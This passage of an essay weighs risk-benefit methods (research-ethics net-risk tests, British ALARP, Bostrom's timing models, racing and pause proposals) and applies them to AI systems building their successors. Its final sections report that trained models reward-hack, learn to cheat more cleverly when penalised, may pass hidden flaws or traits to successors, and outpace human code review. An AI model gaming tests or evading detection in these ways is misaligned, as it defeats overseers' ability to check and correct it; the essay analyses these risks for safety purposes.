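Wendler and Miller think that component analysis draws an arbitrary line. Researchers sometimes scan the brains of people with depression who are not taking medication. Component analysis counts the scans as non-therapeutic, so a committee may approve them if the knowledge justifies the risk, including the risk of delaying treatment. A drug trial could leave the same people untreated for the same length of time, as a comparison group. The risk to them and the value of the knowledge might be identical, but the trial has to satisfy clinical equipoise, which it can't do if everyone agrees that treatment is better than none.

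A defender could answer that doctors owe their patients competent care and that leaving people untreated in a treatment trial breaches this duty. *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007), a response to Wendler and Miller, counts the duty of care among the core ideas of what it calls the dominant view. I don't think this fully answers the example, because the people having their brains scanned are going without treatment too.

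It can also be hard to tell which procedures are therapeutic. Wendler and Miller mention that research scans of healthy volunteers occasionally reveal a treatable brain tumour. If any chance of benefit made a procedure therapeutic, almost every procedure would qualify, and a smaller version of the package deal would return.

Neither test automatically catches dangers that arise when procedures interact. If the new liver drug thins the blood, a biopsy may be far more dangerous than usual for patients taking it. A committee that simply added the usual risk of a biopsy to the trial's other risks would then underestimate the danger. It would need to compare the total risk of the trial with and without the biopsy.

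Sometimes the parts can't be separated. If doctors needed the biopsy to choose a safe dose, the drug's benefit would depend on it, and the biopsy's risk would belong in the baseline. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes a later, seven-step version of the net risks test. In the sixth step, the committee considers whether the potential benefits of other procedures justify a net risk. That makes sense when the procedures depend on each other, but otherwise it could again allow benefits to justify the risk of a procedure they don't depend on.

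The patient might reasonably accept the drug and the needle together even when the committee shouldn't approve them. If the trial is her only chance of getting the drug, a 1-in-500 risk of bleeding may be well worth taking. She can only accept or reject the trial as offered, like the town council deciding on a power station with a cheap valve. But the committee can tell the researchers to offer the drug without the needle.

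Bernabe and colleagues have a different objection to both tests, which they think mix up four jobs: finding out what the risks and benefits are, weighing them, looking for ways to reduce the risks, and making the decision. The company or researchers proposing a study usually know most about its dangers, so they should do much of the first job. Committee members could then score the study on several points and give each point a weight, which would show where they disagreed and might make their discussions clearer. But a single total for the study could still hide a useless biopsy unless they also scored the study without it.

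Another objection is that "necessary" is too strict. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* argues that scientific necessity isn't the only good reason to require something of participants, since extra samples or scans can make a study more valuable, including to later studies. That seems right, but almost any sample might be useful someday, so researchers who want extra tissue for later work should have to say what they expect to learn from it. The committee can then compare that benefit with the risk of taking the tissue.

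Despite these difficulties, judging the study as a whole is no safer. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* argues that the conventional approach isn't accurate enough to identify all the net risks in a study, and that either of the newer tests would help. A committee that looks only at the study's overall risks and benefits may never notice that the biopsy was unnecessary. It can instead assess each procedure first, then correct for interactions and cumulative risks.

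### How much should it cost to remove a risk?

Suppose a special scan could replace the biopsy but would cost £5,000 per patient. Neither test shows whether the biopsy would still be necessary. British safety law has had an answer to this sort of question since the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949.

A miner died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure unless this wasn't reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave the danger in place only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the effort and expense of removing it.

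Safety professionals now call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". It is stricter than the break-even formula, because the owner may have to spend more than the safety improvement is worth. It also puts the burden of proof on the owner, whereas the injured smoker in an American court has to show that a safer design was available.

The cheap valve shows the difference. It saved the power company an expected 4.65 units and caused the town an expected loss of 4, so the total was slightly higher with the cheap valve. ALARP would still require the company to fit the better one, because giving up 4.65 to spare other people a loss of 4 is not grossly disproportionate.

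*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies this standard. The regulator divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. In the middle band, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of the benefits if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and the regulator doesn't usually ask for further action.

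Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the British nuclear industry considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 for each year that a plant operates, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

The Executive's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year, or about 1 in 4,000 over the plant's lifetime. The next table shows how much eliminating that chance would be worth.

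| Harm from an explosion | People harmed | Value of preventing each case | Value after multiplying by the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |

Eliminating the danger would prevent an expected 0.005 deaths and some injuries, with a total value of about £9,300. The values used come from the early 2000s, so a company would need newer ones today, but the method is the same.

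If the equipment to do so cost £60,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An ALARP analysis first multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. According to the guidance, this factor is unlikely to exceed 10, even for a disaster this large. At a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000, so it would have to buy the equipment. At a factor of 3, the limit would be about £28,000 and the company could refuse, but it would have to justify using the smaller factor.

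An economist might call this wasteful. Counting only deaths, the company would spend £12 million for each one it expected to prevent. At the regulator's valuation of a life, the same money should be able to prevent about nine deaths elsewhere.

The usual reply is that the company would keep the money rather than spend it on preventing deaths elsewhere, while the plant's neighbours would bear the danger. Its engineers may well have underestimated the risk too, since they can't check an estimate of one explosion in 100,000 years against experience. I find this reply convincing for a private company but weaker for a public railway or hospital, where money spent on one precaution may come out of the budget for another.

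Others complain that ALARP is vague. A disproportion factor can be 2 or 10, and a company may not know which one a court would accept until after an accident. In practice, the regulator mostly asks whether a company has followed established good practice, so few companies need to calculate a factor. That helps with scaffolding and boilers, but much less with a new technology that has no established good practice yet.

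Removing cost from the test doesn't make it clearer, as European regulators found with medical devices. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes a rule that required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2010 the European Commission objected to a technical standard that treated this rule as similar to ALARP, and its drafters then clarified that the rule left no room for economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised companies to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Companies will nearly always consider cost, and ALARP at least requires them to show how they did so.

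### Room below the ceiling

ALARP restricts added risk even below the limit at the top of the middle band. For example, suppose a nuclear plant exposes its neighbours to a 2-in-a-million risk of death each year, and the operator wants to fit a cheaper part that would raise this to 50 in a million. The new risk would be only half the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the operator would still have to keep the safer part unless doing so cost grossly more than it was worth.

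This duty still applies in the bottom band. The regulator rarely presses for more precautions there, but the operator must take any that are reasonably practicable. Leaving uranium out of a cigar costs nothing, so the duty would rule out the uranium even if it carried only a one-in-a-billion risk. The international ban on adding radioactive substances to goods that people inhale also rules it out, without any calculation.

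For medical research, *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* also distinguishes the duty to minimise risks from an absolute limit on the net risks that remain. The limit would forbid a trial that would predictably kill its participants, however valuable the knowledge. Researchers must still minimise the risks of a trial that stays below the limit. For example, they shouldn't give a child a pointless blood test, even though its risk is well below any limit.

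There is much less agreement about the upper limit on risk. Segal and Wendler (2024) write in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* that research regulations set no limit for adults who consent, yet most committees regard some risks as too high even for them. One explanation is that very dangerous studies could damage public trust in research, but Segal and Wendler object that the problem would then depend on the public finding out. Wendler and Miller point out that we let adults face serious danger for other people's benefit as firefighters or soldiers, so a strict limit for research would need special justification.

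Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter is a limit on the risk to humanity as a whole. When he proposed it in 2023, the benefit he had in mind was learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. If an AI project had a 0.5% chance of killing everyone, and an addition raised this to 1.9%, both figures would be below Aaronson's own limit of 2%. But with 8 billion people alive, the addition would bring 112 million expected deaths, and someone who only checked that the total was below 2% would not have to say what benefit justified them.

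The same problem could arise with official limits on the risk from AI. Koessler and colleagues discuss *risk thresholds*, which set how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might prohibit a model from raising the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. In other industries, a company typically estimates the risk, adds safety measures if the estimate is above the threshold, and repeats the process. If that is all the company does, it can stop as soon as it gets below the threshold, even if the next safety measure would be free.

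Koessler and colleagues say that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and that risk thresholds could give companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities that should trigger extra safety measures, and they want risk thresholds to help set them. They also list ALARP among the other standards regulators can use to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

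Such estimates matter less for testing whether a risk is necessary than for testing whether it is below a ceiling. A committee doesn't need to know how often biopsies cause bleeding to reject one that a blood test could replace, just as the smoker didn't need any figures to rank his two cigars.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both kinds of test for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that affect access to jobs or education. The Commission's original draft required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible", as the rules for medical devices do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this unworkable and preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have considered reasonableness and weighed costs against benefits. The adopted Article 9(5) instead requires companies to eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development "in as far as technically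 feasible".

Some risk will usually remain. Under the same paragraph, which Koessler and colleagues quote, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". So a company that sells a hiring system can't excuse one unacceptable hazard by saying the system is safe overall. Nor should it be able to keep a hazard it could feasibly design out just because the hazard is small. The phrase "technically feasible" contains no reference to cost, but another paragraph of the article refers to an appropriate balance in carrying out the measures, which gives companies some basis for arguing about expense.

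Article 9 applies to systems with particular high-risk uses, so it wouldn't normally cover a company's decision to let a model design its own successor. For general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, Koessler and colleagues cite a different provision, which requires risk management measures to be proportionate to the risks and to take their severity and probability into account. A company might satisfy that wording by putting stronger safeguards around a self-improving model, without having to show that it needed to build one.

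## When can speed or competition justify extra risk?

Some precautions delay the benefit. If a hospital spends an extra year studying a new heart drug's side effects, some patients whom the drug would have saved will die. The hospital has to weigh those deaths against the ones the study prevents. People who want AI companies to move quickly make a similar argument. They accept that waiting might avoid some of the danger but point out that people also die during the delay.

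### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the 8 billion people alive.

Suppose AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, but launching it might kill everyone. During a year's delay, 0.75% of the people alive today would die, while a catastrophe would kill all of them. If only these people count, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.2%.

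The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk is p now and q after a year, launching now saves 1 − p of today's population, while waiting saves 0.9925 × (1 − q). These are equal when p − q = 0.0075 × (1 − q). To break even, waiting therefore has to lower the risk by 0.675 percentage points if the risk after the wait is 10%, and by 0.375 points if it is 50%.

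If the technology would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths, and lowering the risk by about 0.075 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. So someone who exaggerates tenfold how many deaths the technology would prevent also exaggerates, by the same factor, how much a year's delay must lower the risk to be justified.

We could also count years of life instead of deaths. Most people who die in a given year are old. If the technology would give each of them ten more years, a year's delay loses 600 million years of life. A catastrophe would take about 40 years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion in all, so the delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.19 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the technology would let everybody live for another thousand years or more, each death would mean far more lost years,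 whether during the delay or in the catastrophe, and the threshold would return to roughly 0.75 points. An even larger benefit doesn't raise the threshold further, for the same reason that a larger benefit didn't justify adding useless risk in the break-even formula.

All this assumes that delaying AI by a year delays the cures by a year. Bostrom himself notes, about systems just short of superintelligence, that many medical innovations must go through long clinical trials and then need more time to reach people around the world. If trials or factory capacity were holding the cures back, a year's delay in AI might cause less than a year's worth of deaths.

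Whether a year's delay could remove 0.75 percentage points of risk depends on how large the risk is to begin with. Someone who puts the total at 0.5% would say it couldn't. The economist Li Gan uses a scenario with a much larger risk in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Based on figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about AI, the scenario starts from a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development goes at full speed. One policy that delays development by no more than a year lowers that risk to 8%. The reduction of 67 points is nearly 90 times what the calculation requires, although losing control might not kill everyone. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but even if the reduction were overstated by a factor of fifty, it would still exceed 0.75 points.

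### Bostrom's two answers

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considered the losses from delay much earlier, and counted future people as well. It estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ human beings at a time, so each second's delay in settling it loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom still concludes that reducing risk matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically delay technology only by years or decades. If humanity's future could last a billion years, raising the probability that we get that future by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years of delay.

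Someone who counts only existing people should accept a delay of about 16 months for the same percentage-point reduction in risk. The difference between 16 months and 10 million years comes almost entirely from whether future people count.

Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately leaves them out. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would give them about 1,400. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%.

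This figure compares launching today with never launching, so it resembles the town council's vote on a power station it can't change. A patient who must choose between surgery today and no surgery ever should accept much worse odds than one who can wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom then considers models that allow waiting, with very different results. The table shows the optimal wait in his simplest one, depending on the risk today and how quickly safety work reduces it.

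| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

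The yearly falls are relative, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%. The longest waits come when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because if it achieves nothing, waiting only means more people die, and if it goes very fast, a short wait is enough. Even on these assumptions, a developer facing a 50% risk that fell by 10% each year would not be justified in launching now, although 50% is far below 97%.

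The waits in the table come from a formula:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which it shrinks (about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). The death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But that is more than three times the current death rate. This makes waiting look worse, because the model applies the full rate from the start, whereas real people with 40 years left mostly die towards the end of that time.

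If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months with the death rate Bostrom assumes and about 11 years with the actual rate of 0.75%. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged, so the right answer on his other assumptions lies between the two. But much of the urgency in this case comes from a simplification about when people die.

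In one of Bostrom's later models, safety work speeds up once developers have a finished system, because they can test it before releasing it. He supposes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for another year. If such a system already existed and carried a 20% risk, the best pause in this model would be 1.3 years. In some of these cases he favours hurrying through development to reach the useful pause sooner. That advice depends on how likely the developer is to pause, because if competition makes it skip the pause, hurrying only brings the danger sooner.

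### Is it the right operation?

Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. His *Full speed ahead!* argues that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which most people care about, and never mentions consent. Häggström thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom could answer critics by disowning the recommendations and saying he had only worked out where one moral view leads, and he dreads the paper reaching policymakers.

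Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that doing so may be part of a more plausible view. He also thinks governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That may well be true of most government budgets, but it doesn't follow that citizens would be indifferent to human extinction if they could all live out their own lives happily first, and one commenter doubted that any elected politician would say so.

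The same commenter argued that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. This is a little unfair, since under the go/no-go model a gamble is justified only if it has at least about a 3% chance of success, which medieval elixirs didn't have. But 3% is still an alarmingly low threshold for risking human extinction.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in the model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept that on behalf of the 96%. Comparing averages leaves out whether some people may be sacrificed so that others live longer.

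People also differ in how long they can wait. A woman of 85 with heart failure may die before a safer launch, while her great-grandson could wait decades. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best wait. This is the most sympathetic argument for speed. But a patient who chooses risky surgery gambles with her own life, while a failed launch would kill everyone else too. Bostrom would reply that everyone else is also mortal, but a five-year-old has much more to gain from waiting for a safer launch than an 85-year-old does.

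Bostrom accepts that the best date to launch superintelligence could move back considerably if anti-ageing therapies came from ordinary medical research or more specialised AI. If we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time, since most people would still expect to be alive then. Deaths from ageing are a reason to pursue whatever would prevent them soonest at an acceptable risk, and it takes a separate argument to show that superintelligence would do so.

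### Growth against extinction

The benefits of AI would presumably include wealth as well as longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it. He presented the work at Princeton's Markus' Academy lecture series (2023). As Bostrom summarises the work, a planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year.

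To illustrate such a calculation with round figures, suppose that running the AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Suppose also that well-being depends on the logarithm of consumption, which was one of Jones's assumptions, so that another 10% adds about 0.1 units of well-being whether people are rich or poor. Finally, assume that a year of life is worth 6 units at the start.

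In the first year the planner gains 0.1 units and takes a 1% risk of losing 6, an expected loss of 0.06, so the AI is worth running. But richer people have more to lose. After ten years a year of life is worth 7 units and the expected loss is 0.07. After forty years it is worth 10 and the expected loss is 0.1, which equals the gain, so the planner should stop. Running the AI for those forty years would carry a one in three chance of killing everyone, and would otherwise make people roughly fifty times richer.

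The answer changes completely if extra wealth matters less as people get richer. Suppose another 10% adds only half as much well-being to someone twice as rich. The planner then stops after about four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of around 4%. With a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, neither planner would start. Bostrom reports that Jones's results are also sensitive to how much extra wealth matters, and adds that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers mortality. That makes sense, because extra years of life can still add a lot of well-being when extra wealth adds little.

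The calculation that justifies a one in three chance of extinction assumes that the danger comes with growth at a fixed rate, so the planner can avoid it only by giving up the growth. Suppose developers could instead halve the yearly risk by slowing growth from 10% to 8%. After the same forty years, a year of life would be worth 9.2 units instead of 10, but the chance of surviving would be 82% instead of 67%. Multiplying the two gives about 7.5 for the slow plan and 6.7 for the fast one, compared with 6 for never using AI. A planner who could choose the slow plan should therefore reject the fast one, even though the fast one is better than having no AI.

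*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Getting out of danger sooner

Waiting also prolongs whatever dangers the world already faces. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As Bostrom describes Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk in the near term.

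A driver on a mountain road where rocks are falling is in a similar position. The longer she stays on it, the more likely a rock is to hit her, which is a reason to speed up. But spending less time on the road doesn't make the bends less sharp, and driving faster makes them more dangerous.

If the dangerous period lasts 50 years and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 39%. If society grew twice as fast and got through the period in 25 years, the total would fall to 22%. But if going faster also doubled the yearly risk, the total would be back at about 40%. And if the danger came from 50 risky inventions, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total would be 39% whether people made them in 25 years or 50.

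So it matters whether a danger comes from the passing of time or from progress itself. Gan credits a 2026 paper by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner with separating the two, and makes a similar distinction within AI. An existing model is dangerous for as long as people use it, while training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. A developer that only slows down still takes all the same steps, with more months of exposure to the models already running. Slowing down therefore reduces the risk only if people use the time to make the models safer.

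This is a good objection to delay for its own sake, but a weaker defence of racing. Richer societies can spend more on vaccines or on guarding nuclear weapons, but they might get richer through many technologies, and the argument gives no particular reason to accelerate the most dangerous one. It also depends on the perilous period ending. If each new invention brings a new danger, reaching the next one sooner doesn't make society safer.

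*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the safety gained by waiting to deploy superintelligence against the other risks humanity faces in the meantime. Bostrom states its rule as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the risk from everything else. Suppose superintelligence has a 90% chance of going well and other catastrophes have a 0.2% chance of ending civilisation each year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it raises the 90% to more than about 90.2%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It can be if other dangers are serious or safety work has nearly stalled, but the rule favours waiting while safety work is still making quick progress.

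### When rivals won't wait

A developer may agree with all this and still say it can't wait, because its rivals will go ahead anyway. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its pledge to halt if it couldn't control its models' risks.

Suppose that a careful company would build superintelligence with a 10% risk of disaster, and a careless one with a 20% risk. If they race, each has an even chance of getting there first. (The figures are again invented.)

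| What the companies do | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 20% |
| Both race with their usual care | 15% |
| Both race and cut corners, adding 6 points each | 21% |
| Both slow down and work on safety | 5% |

If the race looks like the second row, the careful company can truthfully say that its taking part makes the world safer. If its arrival pushes both companies into cutting corners, staying out would have been slightly safer. Outsiders can't easily tell which row describes the race, and perhaps the company can't either, because it will tend to think of itself as the careful one. Its rival probably thinks the same about itself, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

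Neither company can achieve the 5% in the last row alone, but together they could avoid 10 of the 15 percentage points in the second row. Competition therefore excuses a company for not reaching 5% by itself, but not for refusing a workable offer to slow down together. Nor does it justify skipping a precaution that takes no time, since taking that precaution wouldn't help the rival.

A company that is ahead can also delay somewhat without falling behind. Bostrom describes a front-runner using its lead for extra safety work, and finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He adds that it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about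 a year to catch up if the leader halted. If these estimates are right, competition would hardly excuse the leading country for refusing a three-month delay, though it might excuse refusing a three-year one.

A longer delay would require rivals to agree. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that their biggest data centres were idle. Longer bans worry him more. A government moratorium might exempt the military, and an international one might lead to giving up advanced AI permanently or require oppressive enforcement. These are reasons to design an agreement carefully, but he doesn't present them as proof that no agreement could work.

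The joint statement that Jack Clark reproduced called for the option to buy time. In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, Amodei argued that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could provide an extra year or two for safety research and testing. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), he proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

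Evaluators could let each company check whether the other is keeping a bargain, which would make a later agreement to slow down more believable, though evaluators don't slow anyone down themselves. The calls also make the argument from rivals easier to test, because a company that says only its competitors prevent it from waiting should be able to name the terms on which it would wait.

The AI Futures Project has suggested several possible terms, which Gan describes:

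- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a rule that companies use only models at least nine months old to do AI research
- a cap on risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which outside assessors would enforce

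A 1% monthly cap is less strict than it sounds, because a company that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would accumulate a total risk of about 26%. Like the thresholds for nuclear plants, the cap would need to come with a duty to remove any remaining risk that the company could reasonably avoid.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap close to this one and a delay of no more than a year. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take about three months, and the work would take just over 17 months. The company would have 30 months, including 18 months of normal development and the 12-month delay. The regulator could therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57%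 as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured how productive it is. If it falls short, a regulator will have to choose between letting the risk exceed the cap and letting a rival catch up.

### Precautions that backfire

Some people doubt that slowing down or adding safeguards would help, because a precaution that prevents small disasters might lead to a larger one. For example, a flood wall keeps out ordinary floods, so people build houses behind it. When an exceptional flood comes over the wall, it destroys far more than it would have if the wall had never been built.

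Whether the wall was a mistake depends on the total damage over time, not just the size of that last flood. Suppose that without the wall the town suffers a flood every ten years that does £10 million of damage. With it, the town floods once a century and loses £60 million. The worst flood does six times as much damage, but the total over a century falls from £100 million to £60 million. If so many people moved in behind the wall that the flood cost £150 million, the town would have been better off without the wall, or better still with a wall and a ban on building behind it.

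Bostrom lists several ways an AI pause could backfire like this. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leapt ahead when the pause ended, before society had a chance to get used to weaker systems. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.

The jump after a pause isn't inevitable, though. Gan's preferred policy relies on the same growth in computing power. In his scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Whether the restart is safer or more dangerous depends on what the rules for ending the pause let the company do with the extra power.

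Binder argues that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a developer is willing to launch at any risk below 10%, and the risk is now 15%. If a new technique cuts it to 9%, he launches, and everyone faces a 9% chance of disaster that year. The technique helped if a more reckless rival would otherwise have launched at 15%, but it did harm if everyone would otherwise have waited for a better technique that cut the risk to 2%.

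A developer could use such stories to excuse leaving out almost any safeguard. Binder's example works only because the developer is free to launch at 9%, and a rule against launching above 2% would let everyone use the technique without that danger. Someone who wants to leave out a safeguard because it might backfire should have to show how it would, and why limiting what people do with the extra safety wouldn't solve the problem.

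## What risk is added when AI systems build their successors?

In the break-even formula, d stood for the chance that an addition ruins a project that would otherwise have succeeded. To find d for recursive self-improvement, we have to compare it with people building equally capable systems more slowly. As an invented example, suppose human engineers would take six years to build a system with a 10% risk of disaster, while AI systems could build an equally capable one in two years with a 16% risk. Then d is 6 percentage points. The other 10 points are the danger of having such a capable system at all, which people would face on either route. A critic who blames self-improvement for all 16 points is including that shared danger, and a defender who says that humans could build something just as dangerous is discussing only the shared danger, not the 6 points that self-improvement adds.

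The answer changes if we compare the two routes on the same date. After two years the engineers would have a weaker and presumably safer system, so the gap in risk would probably be more than 6 points. But part of that gap would be risk that the slower route only postpones. Forecasts that cover a fixed number of years combine this postponed risk with the risk that the slower route avoids.

The slower route also has dangers. According to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano fears that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, somebody might well steal it. If AI systems made fewer mistakes than tired engineers, d could be negative, but there are several reasons to expect it to be positive.

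### Less time, and flaws that spread

Suppose a company takes twelve months to get from one model to the next, and outsiders spend that time studying the older one. If AI doubles the pace, they have six months to study each model. This assumes that each new model is as big an advance as before and that the outsiders work no faster.

The reviewers may also work faster, because AI can run tests too. Suppose half of the twelve-month review is testing that AI can do twice as fast, and the other half is work that can't be sped up, such as finding out how customers misuse the model or passing a law. The review then takes nine months, but the next model still arrives after six. AI may also speed up safety work less than work on making models more capable, because it's much harder to score whether a model is honest than whether it makes a program run faster.

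Outsiders may get less than the full six months, because a model can start helping to build its successor before the public knows it exists. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. Nobody outside the company can tell whether each was a full step beyond the one before, but the training runs ended a couple of months apart at most.

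Speed is one worry. Another is that a model with a hidden flaw might pass it on to the successor it designs. Similarly, if a clerk makes ten photocopies of a letter, each from the previous copy, a smudge on the third appears on all the later ones, whereas it would affect only that copy if she made them all from the original.

Suppose each handover from one model to the next has a 98% chance of preserving the aims people intended. If the handovers are independent and nobody repairs a failure, the chance of losing those aims over ten handovers is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

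The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 98% is our confidence that one training method works, and the method either always works or always fails, then ten handovers are no riskier than one. If each model is harder to check than the last, and the probability drops by a point each time, from 98% to 89%, the chance that the aims survive all ten handovers is only about 51%. Also, d is less than 18 points, because human engineers can also fail to give a model the aims they intended. If they had a 99% chance of preserving those aims at each step, the aims would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten steps, and d would be about 9 points.

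Nobody knows how likely the added harms are, but there is some evidence that one model can pass traits to another unnoticed. In slides for a talk, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes experiments on what he calls subliminal learning. A "teacher" model writes data, such as lists of numbers, and researchers train a "student" model on it. The student can pick up the teacher's traits even though the data seems unrelated to them. The effect seems to depend on both models starting from the same base model, so it might not carry over to a successor trained from scratch.

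Testing each new model should catch some flaws, but it can also favour flaws that are hard to detect. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Testing would then stop clumsy cheaters from building successors but might let skilled ones through.

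### Work that people can no longer check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. The typical engineer there merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. If an engineer used to spend a fifth of her day reviewing code and now spends all of it on review, she has five times as many hours for eight times as much code, so each line gets about five-eighths as much attention as before. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, but even lines that weren't worth writing have to be checked.

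She may also understand less of what she reads. Christiano predicted in October that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

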